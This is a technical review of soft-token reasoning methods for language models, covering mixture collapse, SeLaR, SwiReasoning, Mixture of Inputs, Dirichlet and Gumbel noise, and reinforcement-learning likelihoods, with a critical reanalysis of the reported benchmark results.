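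Soft Thinking usually runs at a temperature of 0.6, which raises the coupling by two thirds. Any coupling above 1.2 before that increase would therefore amplify imbalances.

The two-token calculation leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A geometric mixture can favour a third token that is plausible after both components. The rollouts can't show this because they compare only two tokens at each step.

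The loop alone also can't explain how quickly mixtures collapse in QwQ-32B. In the "so"/"let" example from Wu and colleagues, the imbalance $u$ was only 0.12, yet "me" became more than 3,000 times less likely than "I". Without a field, the equation would need a coupling of about 67 to produce that ratio in one step, which means "let" by itself would have to make "me" about $10^{29}$ times likelier than "I". A strong field could also produce the ratio, but the fields in the two models Backour measured were small. Distortion inside the network is the more likely cause of collapse in a single step, and the loop would then keep the losing branch from recovering.

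### Correcting mixtures of many tokens

If the loop changes the weights predictably, a program could in principle adjust them in advance to cancel the change. Backour asks how much the program would need to know about the context to do this for $K$ tokens. The weights in a mixture of $K$ tokens must sum to one, so only $K-1$ of them are independent. He represents the mixture by a list $a$ of the logarithms of the ratios between weights. If $x$ is the model's numerical representation of the context, one decoding step turns $a$ into $\Phi(x, a)$.

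The program replaces $a$ with a corrected mixture $f(a, r(x))$, where $r(x)$ consists of $m$ numbers computed from the context. Suppose it succeeds for just one mixture, $\bar a$, in every context close to $x_0$:

$$\Phi\big(x, f(\bar a, r(x))\big) = \bar a.$$

If all these functions are smooth, then

$$m \ge \operatorname{rank} D_x\Phi,$$

where $D_x\Phi$ is the matrix that describes how small changes in context alter the next mixture. The proof uses the chain rule. Because the output has to stay constant, the correction must cancel every effect of a change in context. The correction depends on the context only through $m$ numbers, so it can cancel at most $m$ independent effects. If the context can shift all $K-1$ proportions independently, the matrix has rank $K-1$ and the program needs at least $K-1$ numbers. For a mixture of 15 tokens, that is 14.

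The condition on the rank matters, and Backour has not measured it. If changes in context mostly shifted the weights in two or three directions, a few numbers might be enough. An approximate correction might also be good enough for reasoning. But by the theorem, no rule that ignores the context, such as a fixed temperature, can correct the mixture perfectly unless the context has no effect on it.

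This account of collapse rests on one preprint, from September 2026. It covers two families of models, and nearly all the measurements use two components. The benchmark asks for one-word answers about the properties of things, with the reasoning phase switched off, which is very different from working through thousands of steps on a mathematics problem. Comparing trained with random model weights doesn't identify which part of training causes the distortion, although the Pythia checkpoints suggest that pretraining at least contributes. Backour treats unchanged mixture weights as the ideal, whereas a useful search would drop a branch that had clearly failed. No experiment has yet shown that models with less distortion solve more problems.

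### Pushing the mixture away from its top token

Fu and Luo (2026), in *SeLaR*, try to prevent collapse without training or added noise in the weights. Their method keeps the three most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities and computes the entropy, dividing by $\ln 3$ so that it runs from 0 to 1. If this value, $\bar H$, is at or below a threshold, the model samples an ordinary token. Above the threshold, it receives a mixture that the program has moved away from the top token:

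$$\tilde e = e + \bar H\,(e - e_{\text{top}}),$$

where $e$ is the ordinary weighted average. On Qwen3-8B, about one step in ten passed the threshold.

The push can be strong enough to change which token has the largest weight. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $\bar H$ is 0.82, and the new weights are 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.27 and 0.73. With three equal weights, one token's weight becomes negative, and the input leaves the convex hull of the token embeddings.

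Backour interprets the method as an attempt to lower the coupling without letting the mixture fade, but in the two-token equation the push acts more like a field against the token with the most weight. With $L = 4$ and no other field, the 27/73 mixture becomes about 14/86 one step later. This puts its entropy below the thresholds Fu and Luo use, so the model goes back to ordinary tokens. On this simplified reading, the method moves the second-choice token ahead but doesn't keep two branches open. The size of the push depends only on the mixture weights, so the method also fails the condition in Backour's theorem if the context matters at all.

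Fu and Luo believe that both branches survive. They used the logit lens on 200 uncertain steps from AIME 2025 problems to compare the ten highest-ranked tokens after the mixture with those after each of the two leading tokens alone. In deep layers, the overlap was about 0.73 with the top token and 0.40 with the second without the push, and about 0.55 and 0.60 with it. They point out that the two original values would have swapped if the second token had simply replaced the first.

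But these averages could also come from mixtures that collapse onto different tokens at different steps. Suppose the mixture collapsed completely onto the second token at 60% of the steps and onto the top token at the other 40%, with the same overlaps of 0.73 for the token it collapsed onto and 0.40 for the other. The overlaps would then average 0.53 with the top token and 0.60 with the second, almost exactly what Fu and Luo found. The distribution of overlaps at individual steps would distinguish the two explanations.

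Accuracy improved on all four models. The table shows averages over GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Model | Sampling | Greedy | Soft Thinking | SeLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.96 | 56.05 | 57.53 | 61.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.68 | 75.96 | 76.99 | 83.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.38 | 83.23 | 80.23 | 84.83 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.76 | 51.17 | 50.81 | 60.53 |

The largest gain, on Qwen3-8B, comes entirely from solving six more of the sixty AIME problems, while scores on the other three benchmarks fell slightly overall. Fu and Luo chose a separate threshold for each benchmark to maximize its score. With one threshold for all five benchmarks, the best average was 80.86, and the mean over the five thresholds they tried was 79.56, just below ordinary sampling. Mixing five tokens instead of three lowered the AIME 2025 score from 80.00% to 53.33%, or eight problems,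 so either the method is very sensitive to its settings or the results are very noisy.

The ablation fits the collapse account better than the headline scores do. Without the push, the average on Qwen3-8B fell to 75.74, almost the same as greedy decoding. The entropy gate uses mixtures at exactly the steps where sampling could plausibly have picked different tokens. If those mixtures collapse onto their top tokens, the model follows the top token at each of these steps, as it would under greedy decoding. The push may help mainly by sending the model down a different single path. Feeding in only the second token at uncertain steps would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

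### Switching between soft and discrete steps

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite, that a model reasoning only with soft tokens spreads probability over too many paths and fails to settle on one. The method alternates between blocks of soft and ordinary steps, and records the entropy at the start of each block. A soft block ends as soon as entropy falls below that value. An ordinary block ends when entropy rises above it, but only after at least 512 steps, which gives the model time to develop one line of reasoning.

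Shi's team reports an average entropy of 0.444 in soft blocks and 0.213 in ordinary ones as evidence that soft steps explore more. But the switching rule itself would produce such a difference, because it starts soft blocks when entropy is high and ends them when it drops. High entropy in the next prediction also doesn't show that the model is still following several earlier paths, so these figures don't contradict the evidence for collapse.

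Soft steps are rare. Some AIME runs switched between soft and ordinary steps as many as 151 times within a limit of 38,912 tokens. A run with that many switches contains at least 75 ordinary blocks of 512 steps or more, which leaves fewer than 2% of its steps for soft inputs. The softmax loop has little time to amplify an imbalance in such short soft blocks, but only because the method abandons the mixture.

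| Model | Sampling | Soft Thinking | SwiReasoning | Sampling, Fu and Luo | SwiReasoning, Fu and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.20 | 58.13 | 62.88 | 60.96 | 57.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.91 | 77.45 | 80.94 | 79.68 | 76.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.38 | 80.23 | 84.30 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.46 | 51.52 | 61.26 | 57.76 | 59.28 |

Shi and colleagues report gains of about two to three points on the same five benchmarks, with eight runs on each AIME set. In their tests, Soft Thinking also scored below ordinary sampling on all four models. When Fu and Luo reran SwiReasoning with the published code and settings, it beat sampling on only one of three models. Most of the disagreement on Qwen3-8B comes from AIME 2024, where one team reports 79.17% and the other 60.00%. A single run that solved 18 of 30 problems would score 60.00%, so chance may explain part of the gap.

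Some of the reported gain may not come from keeping alternatives open. When a soft block ends, the program blends the embedding of the end-of-thinking marker into the next input, initially with a weight of 30%, which nudges the model towards finishing. Without this marker, the average on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 62.88 to 60.04, slightly below sampling. A second setting controls how much of the start-of-thinking marker goes into the first soft step. Shi's team tuned it separately for each model and benchmark. With the best single value across all benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 61.85.

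SwiReasoning can also limit the number of switches and then force an answer. Shi and colleagues report that it uses tokens 57% to 79% more efficiently than ordinary chain of thought on limited budgets. But their baseline often ran out of tokens before it answered. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, Qwen3-8B scored 0% with ordinary reasoning cut off at 1,024 tokens, although guessing would give about 25%.

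An ablation on Qwen3-1.7B separates the effect of forcing an answer from the effect of the soft steps. On MATH500, ordinary reasoning cut off after about 1,000 tokens scored 25.6%. Forcing an answer without soft steps scored 68.6% at about 1,200 tokens, and restoring the soft steps raised this to 72.4% at a similar length. Across all five benchmarks, the soft steps added 3.24 points. This is the most direct evidence that soft steps help, but it covers only one small model with very short reasoning, and disabling them probably also removed the blended markers.

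SeLaR samples ordinary tokens at roughly nine in ten steps on Qwen3-8B, and SwiReasoning does so at nearly all steps. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity from sampling contributes to their results, and they relate this to Wu's finding that soft thinking improves when the mixture weights are random.

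## Adding randomness: sampled tokens, Dirichlet draws and Gumbel noise

Reasoning with plain concept tokens is deterministic. This affects quality because a run that starts repeating itself has little chance of stopping. Suppose a loop reaches an uncertain token once every 20 steps, and the model assigns a 10% probability to tokens that would break the loop. Greedy decoding never picks one of them, but with sampling the loop has only about a 26% chance of lasting 256 steps. Determinism also makes repeated attempts identical, while majority voting needs runs that differ, as does reinforcement learning, which rewards the better ones.

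Researchers have proposed three ways to restore randomness without training: mixing in a sampled token, drawing the mixture weights from a Dirichlet distribution, and adding Gumbel noise. The usual top-p setting of 0.95 limits all three. When one token has a probability of 95% or more, the filter removes every other token, and the remaining token's weight must be 1. The three methods therefore add randomness only at steps where no token reaches 95%.

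### Mixture of Inputs

Zhuang and colleagues published Mixture of Inputs in May 2025, the same month as Soft Thinking. At each step, the model randomly samples an ordinary token and adds it to the text. The next input blends that token's embedding with the probability-weighted average of token embeddings.

The blend comes from a Bayesian calculation. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of mixture weights. Its parameters $\alpha_k$ work like counts of earlier observations, so after new counts $c_k$ the expected weight of token $k$ is

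$$w_k = \frac{\alpha_k + c_k}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + c_j)}.$$

Zhuang's team sets $\alpha_k = H p_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$ and $H$ is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The sampled token counts as $\beta + 1 - H$ observations, where $\beta$ is a setting that the user chooses, and all other tokens count as zero. The counts add up to $\beta + 1$, which gives

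$$w_k = \frac{H p_k + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_k}{\beta + 1} = \lambda p_k + (1-\lambda)\, y_k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{H}{\beta + 1}.$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. The method moves the input a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the sampled token to the plain mixture, and further when the model is less certain.

By this formula the fraction is tiny. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. Dividing that by 11.9, the logarithm of a 150,000-token vocabulary, gives an $H$ of only 0.075. If the model samples B and $\beta = 1$, B gets a weight of 97%, A gets 2% and C gets 0.4%. Zhuang and colleagues write that the weights approach the model's own distribution as $H$ approaches 1, but their formula allows this only if $\beta$ is zero. With $\beta = 1$, the sampled token would still supply half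 the input at maximum entropy.

The Bayesian interpretation is also inexact, because a randomly sampled token gives no new information about which continuation is right. A more practical reason to favour the sampled token is that it appears in the text, so whatever follows has to fit it.

The tests covered four models and four tasks: AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and Count Down 4, in which the model must reach a target number by combining four given numbers. The table shows the average over the four tasks.

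| Model | Sampling | Plain mixture | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.86 | 60.96 | 74.15 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.09 | 46.97 | 55.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.09 | 41.36 | 41.65 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.28 | 47.90 | 60.33 |

Mixture of Inputs gains 1.8 points over sampling on average and scores higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The plain mixture scores lower than sampling in 12 of them, and the largest losses are in programming. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron falls from 39.92% with sampling to 16.04% with the plain mixture.

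Since the sampled token nearly always has the largest weight, the gap between Mixture of Inputs and sampling measures what the other tokens add, though part of the gap may come from tuning. On AIME and Count Down 4, Zhuang's team reports the best result from a grid of settings. The grid had 12 combinations of temperature and top-p for sampling but 72 settings for Mixture of Inputs, which tried each combination with six values of $\beta$. In the paper's appendix, the gains also appear in averages over the whole grid, which suggests that choosing the best setting isn't their only cause.

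The team fixed the settings in advance for the other two benchmarks, where the gains average 1.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. The paper describes its scores as averages over five runs, but every GPQA score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which would be very unlikely for five-run averages. If the scores come from single runs, the four GPQA gains amount to four, eight, one and one more correct answers.

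The effect of $\beta$ is hard to reconcile with the idea that richer inputs help. The largest gains are on Count Down 4, at 3.2 points on average, and the method does best there when $\beta$ is above 1, which moves the input closer to an ordinary sampled token. AIME is the only benchmark where low values work best. The method slowed QwQ-32B's output by only 3.7%.

### Dirichlet draws

Wu and colleagues keep the mixture and make its weights random, an approach they call Stochastic Soft Thinking. They want the new weights to be non-negative and sum to one, to vary without bias around the model's probabilities, and to stay spread over several tokens. One of their two methods draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\gamma p_k$. (Mixture of Inputs uses a Dirichlet distribution only to calculate an average, whereas this method draws from it.)

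The average weight of each token equals its probability, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_k) = \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\gamma + 1},$$

so a larger $\gamma$ keeps the draws closer to the model's own distribution. In the example with A, B and C, the weight of A has a standard deviation of 0.35 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.22 at $\gamma = 4$ and 0.15 at $\gamma = 10$. Small values of $\gamma$ also change the shape of the distribution. When a parameter is below 1, draws pile up near zero for that token. At $\gamma = 1$ this holds for every token, and most of the weight often goes to just one of them.

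### Gumbel noise

The other method adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each token's probability. Each token gets its own noise value, $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The token with the largest total is an exact random sample from the model's distribution, a result known as the Gumbel-max property.

This works because $-\ln u$ behaves like a random waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of one per unit of time. Dividing it by $p_k$ gives a waiting time for an event with rate $p_k$, and the token with the shortest wait has the largest total. Among such events, the probability of happening first is proportional to the event's rate, so a token with a probability of 30% has the largest total 30% of the time.

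Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice of a winner with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The table follows one draw.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.31 | −0.10 | −2.60 |
| Weight at $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
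| Weight at $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weight at $\tau = 2$ | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Weight at $\tau = 5$ | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mixture turns into the single token B, and the method becomes ordinary sampling. As $\tau$ increases, the weights approach an even split. B has the largest weight at every value of $\tau$, because dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change their order. The Gumbel temperature therefore controls how soft the mixture is, but not which token has the most weight. The model's own temperature, usually 0.6, changes the probabilities before the noise is added, so it affects how often each token has the most weight.

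With embeddings at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the draw at $\tau = 0.5$ puts the input at about (6, 0), while the plain concept token is at (3, 1). B's weight is 60% because its noise value is large; the model still gives B a probability of 30%. If we read the weights as the strengths of competing hypotheses, a single Gumbel draw gives the wrong strengths.

### Softness and randomness

Wu and colleagues found that Gumbel noise combines softness and randomness better than Dirichlet draws do. They measured softness as the entropy of the random weights, and randomness as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those weights and the model's original distribution. At $\gamma = 1$, Dirichlet weights were random but concentrated mostly on one token. At larger $\gamma$, they became softer but stayed close to the original distribution. With Gumbel noise, raising $\tau$ made the mixtures softer while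 the divergence stayed high.

The divergence is an imperfect measure of randomness because it measures how far the draws are from the original probabilities. At a very high Gumbel temperature, every draw gives nearly the same even split, so the draws hardly vary but can still be far from those probabilities.

If the network's output depends mostly on the token with the largest weight, it is more useful to know how often each token ranks first. We can calculate this directly for two tokens, A at 75% and B at 25%.

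| Method | Average weight of A | Share of draws led by B | Share of draws with a weight above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept token | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary sampling | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Dirichlet, $\gamma = 1$ | 75% | 22% | 46% |
| Dirichlet, $\gamma = 4$ | 75% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Dirichlet, $\gamma = 8$ | 75% | 6% | 4% |
| Gumbel, $\tau = 0.5$ | 72% | 25% | 48% |
| Gumbel, $\tau = 1$ | 68% | 25% | 15% |

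Dirichlet draws get the average weight right, but B leads less often as the mixtures become softer. At $\gamma = 4$, which Wu's experiments used, B leads half as often as under sampling. A model that follows the top token would then behave as though its temperature were about 0.56 times the value the user set. Gumbel draws with $\tau = 1$ are about as soft, but B still leads in a quarter of them. Their average weights are slightly off, though, so they meet Wu's requirement of unbiasedness only if it refers to the top token rather than the weights.

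The last column also shows that Gumbel mixtures are often close to discrete. At $\tau = 0.5$, the value Wu's team chose, nearly half the draws put more than 95% of the weight on one token, even though the model gave every token a probability well below 1.

### The appeal to Luce's choice axiom

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer Gumbel noise. Luce's choice axiom, from a 1959 theory of how people choose, holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The Gumbel-max property satisfies this axiom. If options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A ranks first twice as often as B, and removing C keeps that ratio, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3.

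The same is true of ordinary sampling from the same probabilities. The axiom concerns which option someone chooses and places no condition on the weights of the others. It can justify the way a Gumbel mixture picks its top token, but it gives no reason to feed the other tokens back as well, or to prefer $\tau = 0.5$ to a temperature close to zero, where almost all the weight is on one token.

Wu's team extends the argument with a theorem about rankings. If we sort the tokens by their noisy totals, the order has the same distribution as drawing tokens one by one without putting them back. In the worked example, the order B, A, C has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.6/0.7$, or about 26%. Likelier tokens tend to rank higher, so the ranking carries some information about the probabilities of the minor components. But only experiments can show whether the model can use the tokens in second and third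 place.

### Results on three large models

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on the three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks from their replication of Soft Thinking. They tried $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 and $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.9, and settled on $\gamma = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5$ for all models and tasks.

| Model | Sampling | Dirichlet | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
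| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 81.39 | 83.63 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 83.12 | 84.62 |

The 2025 version of the paper gave Gumbel averages of 83.04 for QwQ-32B and 83.41 for Skywork-OR1-32B, which don't match the eight scores beside them. The 2026 conference version has the same scores but corrects the averages, and the corrected figures are shown here. The correction raises the gain over sampling from 0.7 to 1.3 points for QwQ-32B and from 0.4 to 1.6 points for Skywork-OR1-32B.

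Gumbel noise adds 8.1, 3.6 and 5.4 points to plain Soft Thinking on the three models. Most of this gain comes from making the reasoning random again, since ordinary sampling already beats plain Soft Thinking by 7.0, 2.3 and 3.8 points. The mixtures themselves could have contributed at most the remaining 1.0 to 1.6 points.

Results on individual benchmarks also suggest that noise mainly undoes the effects of greedy decoding. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86.41% on HumanEval with plain Soft Thinking, 98.17% with either kind of noise and 97.25% with sampling. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B scored 62.72% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 59.50% with Gumbel noise, exactly what Zhang's team reported for noise-free mixtures with Cold Stop, the rule that ends repetition loops. The match may be a coincidence, but both methods could be helping runs that would otherwise get stuck.

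These results also help show whether the top token dominates inside the network because of its weight or because of its probability in context. In Wu's experiment with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the token with the larger weight was always the more probable one too. Gumbel noise often gives the largest weight to a less probable token. If the network followed the most probable token regardless of weight, adding noise would leave its output close to greedy decoding. The recovery on HumanEval therefore suggests that the weights matter, at least when one is much larger than the others.

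### The noisy mixture and its own top token

Comparing a noisy mixture with its top token alone would show whether the minor components help. No published test of Gumbel soft thinking presents this comparison as an ablation, but the ordinary sampling baseline already provides it. By the Gumbel-max property, feeding back only the top token of each Gumbel mixture is equivalent to sampling from the same filtered distribution. Wu's team used the same temperature and filters for both methods, so the gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points estimate what the other tokens add.

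That estimate favours the mixtures but is imprecise. Gumbel noise scored higher than sampling in 22 of the 24 individual comparisons, which would rarely happen if the two were equally good and the scores were independent. However, about half of QwQ-32B's gain comes from ten extra correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers didn't average over 32 runs. On the three competition sets, where they did, the gains average 0.9 points across the three models. Even with 32 runs, a model's average AIME score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points if it had a 50% chance of solving each of a third of the problems. The researchers also chose $\tau$ from seven values without describing a separate set of problems for tuning. The sampling scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B probably come partly from Zhang's paper.

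A paired comparison would be more sensitive. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which studies how a piece of student writing might have turned out differently, stores the noise from one run and replays it after changing the model's input. Researchers could use the same technique to run each problem twice with identical noise, feeding back the whole mixture in one run and only the top token in the other. The two runs would match until a minor component of the mixture changed the outcome, and they could then see whether the change helped.

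The closest published ablation involves training and adds no noise. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) trains a model on inputs that include soft tokens made from its own predictions. When the researchers replaced each soft token with its most probable token, Gemma2-2B's score on GSM8K fell from 49.28% to 48.35%, which is within the reported spread. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 16.20% to 13.76%. This suggests that the less probable tokens can be useful in training, but it doesn't show that they help a model that never trained on mixtures.

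Even a reliable gain over sampling wouldn't show that the model reasons in parallel. A small contribution from a second token might correct an unlucky draw or nudge the model towards a better wording, without the model following two lines of thought. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing models can't produce soft reasoning with parallel paths, and they attribute the advantage of soft tokens to the richer information they contain.

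### Later tests and repeated attempts

Zheng and colleagues ran Gumbel soft thinking with the settings Wu's team recommended, as an untrained baseline for their reinforcement-learning method. They averaged results over 32 runs on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Sampling, pass@1 | Gumbel, pass@1 | Sampling, pass@32 | Gumbel, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.09 | 56.28 | 83.23 | 82.41 |
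| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.79 | 24.96 | 56.26 | 55.39 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.62 | 73.44 | 88.07 | 89.38 |

On a single attempt, Gumbel noise scores slightly lower than sampling on all three models, but the paper's introduction cites Wu's results as evidence that soft thinking can beat discrete reasoning without training. Model size may explain the conflict. The deficit shrinks from 1.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.2 at 7 billion, and the models in Wu's eight-benchmark test all had 32 billion. Backour found that smaller models preserve more of a mixture, so the minor components may disrupt them more. But the models also differ in family and training, and three small differences are weak evidence of a trend.

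The pass@32 scores test whether soft tokens make repeated attempts more varied. Sampling does better on two models and Gumbel noise on the third, where its lead comes from solving one more problem in each of the two AIME sets. The Llama average for sampling is also too low because it includes an impossible AIME 2025 score of 1.0%. The set has 30 problems, so solving even one gives 3.3%. Correcting this would raise the average to at least 56.7.

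Wu and colleagues had reported a clearer advantage. On MATH500, Gumbel soft thinking scored higher than discrete reasoning for all four Qwen2.5 base models they tested, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and at every $k$ tested, from 1 to 32. Base models are trained only to continue text, without further training in following instructions or reasoning at length. That may be why these small models benefited when those in Zheng's test didn't.

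A method that is ahead at $k = 1$ can stay ahead at larger $k$ just because each attempt is better, so a higher pass@k curve doesn't by itself show that the attempts are more varied. A test of variety should compare how much each method gains as $k$ grows. It should also run ordinary sampling at several temperatures, since a higher temperature can improve pass@32 while lowering pass@1. The Gumbel-max property implies that the random choice of top token is no more varied with soft tokens than with sampling from the same distribution. Any extra variety would have to come from the lower-weighted tokens in the mixture or from the different texts they lead to.

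Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLaR*, tested both kinds of noise on two small models and four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | No soft tokens | 19.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gumbel | 19.1 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dirichlet | 19.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No soft tokens | 32.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gumbel | 28.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Dirichlet | 30.3 | 63.5 |

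The pass@8 gains come almost entirely from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so they give limited support to the idea that noise helps exploration. On that set, Dirichlet noise raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 40.0% to 62.5%, or nine more problems. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, Gumbel noise changed pass@8 by +0.7 points on Llama and −1.1 on Qwen, and Dirichlet noise changed it by −0.5 and −0.2. At pass@1, Dirichlet noise did slightly better than Gumbel noise on both models, the reverse of Wu's ranking. The AMC pass@1 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each problem was attempted only once, so these small differences can't show which kind of noise is better.

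## Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

Noise makes soft thinking random again, which removes one of two obstacles to training it by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem several times and a program scores each attempt, usually by checking the final answer. An update then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. It follows the policy gradient,

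$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(a_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of the other attempts, and $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability of the model's choice at step $t$, given everything before it.

This formula doesn't work on plain concept tokens, because all attempts share the same reasoning and the model makes no choice whose probability an update could raise. Butt et al. point out that one could instead differentiate through the whole chain, since each concept token is a smooth function of the ones before it. But this takes a lot of memory, and they note that the memory requirement limited Coconut, which feeds back hidden states, to six continuous steps.

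Adding noise solves the problem of identical attempts, but the training program must still be able to calculate the likelihood of each noisy input and how that likelihood changes with the model's weights.

### Likelihoods for noisy mixtures

Butt et al. add Gaussian noise to the mixed embedding. If $x_t$ is the noiseless mixture and $\tilde x_t$ is the input the model actually receives, then

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \sigma n_t, \qquad \ln \pi(\tilde x_t) = -\frac{\lVert \tilde x_t - x_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

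where $n_t$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. They set $\sigma$ so that the noise is about a third as large as a typical token embedding.

If tokens A, B and C have embeddings at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), their mixture with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 lies at (3, 1). If noise then moves the input to (4, 0.5) and the attempt succeeds, the update pulls the mixture towards that point, which corresponds to weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The model therefore learns to give B more weight at this step.

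Zheng and colleagues object that different mixtures can produce the same point, so the likelihood doesn't determine which token's probability to credit. This doesn't make the method wrong, because the policy gradient needs the density of the input that the model received, which the Gaussian formula gives. Their more serious objection is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, the noisy point almost never matches any mixture of a few tokens. The parts of the noise that no change in the weights could reproduce drop out of the gradient but still disturb the network's input.

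Zheng's team avoids this problem in SofT-GRPO, their training method, by adding Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities. For each token, the program stores the noisy total $g_i = \ln p_i + \epsilon_i$. Once the weights have changed, it computes the new probabilities and asks what noise would have produced the same totals. The answer is $g_i - \ln p_i$, and its likelihood under the standard Gumbel distribution is

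$$\ln \pi(g) = \sum_i \Big[-(g_i - \ln p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \ln p_i)}\Big].$$

The method is named after GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same problem and limits the size of each update.

If the model hasn't changed since the attempt, the derivative of this expression with respect to $\ln p_i$ is $1 - e^{-\epsilon_i}$. In the earlier example, the noise values for A, B and C were 0.20, 1.10 and −0.30, so the derivatives are 0.18, 0.67 and −0.35. After a successful attempt, the update pushes B up most strongly and pushes C down.

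Zheng and colleagues write the same derivative as $1 - p_i e^{-g_i}$, where the probability cancels because $g_i$ contains $\ln p_i$. The derivative therefore depends only on the noise, and its average is zero for every token. They nevertheless conclude that the method favours tokens with low probabilities, and offer this as a reason for its greater diversity.

Wu and colleagues had proposed using the density of the Gumbel-Softmax weights instead. For $n$ tokens with weights $y_i$ at Gumbel temperature $\tau$, it is

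$$\ln \pi(y) = \sum_i \ln p_i - n \ln \sum_i p_i\, y_i^{-\tau} + \text{terms without } p.$$

For the same draw, the derivatives are 0.02, 0.60 and −0.62. The two formulas give the same gradient on average, but this one's is less noisy. Adding the same number to all the totals changes SofT-GRPO's likelihood without changing the mixture, so part of its gradient reflects noise that never reached the model. But storing the totals is more practical at low Gumbel temperatures, where the minor weights can be so small that a computer rounds them to zero and the density can't be computed.

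### Likelihoods from sampled tokens

A simpler approach builds the mixture from ordinary samples. In *Multiplex Thinking*, the model draws $K$ tokens independently at each step and averages their embeddings. The likelihood is then a product of familiar token probabilities:

$$\ln \pi = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln p(k_j).$$

If the model draws A, B and B, for example, the log-likelihood is $\ln 0.6 + 2\ln 0.3 = -2.92$. The order of the draws doesn't affect the input, but accounting for this only multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so the gradient is exact. When the model is nearly certain, the draws are usually all the same token, and the input is an ordinary token. The main version of the method also reweights the distinct tokens by their probabilities. The printed formula would triple the embedding when three draws are the same, so the code presumably normalizes the weights.

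The paper argues that $K$ independent draws have $K$ times the entropy of one, and that the model therefore explores an exponentially larger space. This overstates how much the inputs vary. As $K$ grows, the calculated entropy goes to infinity, but the average of the draws approaches the plain concept token, which doesn't vary.

Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, sample $k$ different tokens without replacement and weight them by their rescaled probabilities. The exact likelihood is then a sum over the orders in which the model could have drawn them. For the pair A and B, it is

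$$0.6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.3 \times \frac{0.6}{0.7} = 0.71.$$

The number of orders grows quickly with $k$, so they suggest an approximation that multiplies each sampled token's log-probability by its probability and adds up the results. Their main experiments use $k = 2, for which the exact sum has only two terms. The approximation requires the program to treat the multipliers as fixed numbers. Otherwise, a reward would increase $p \ln p$, which would lower the probability of any token below 37% when it should raise it.

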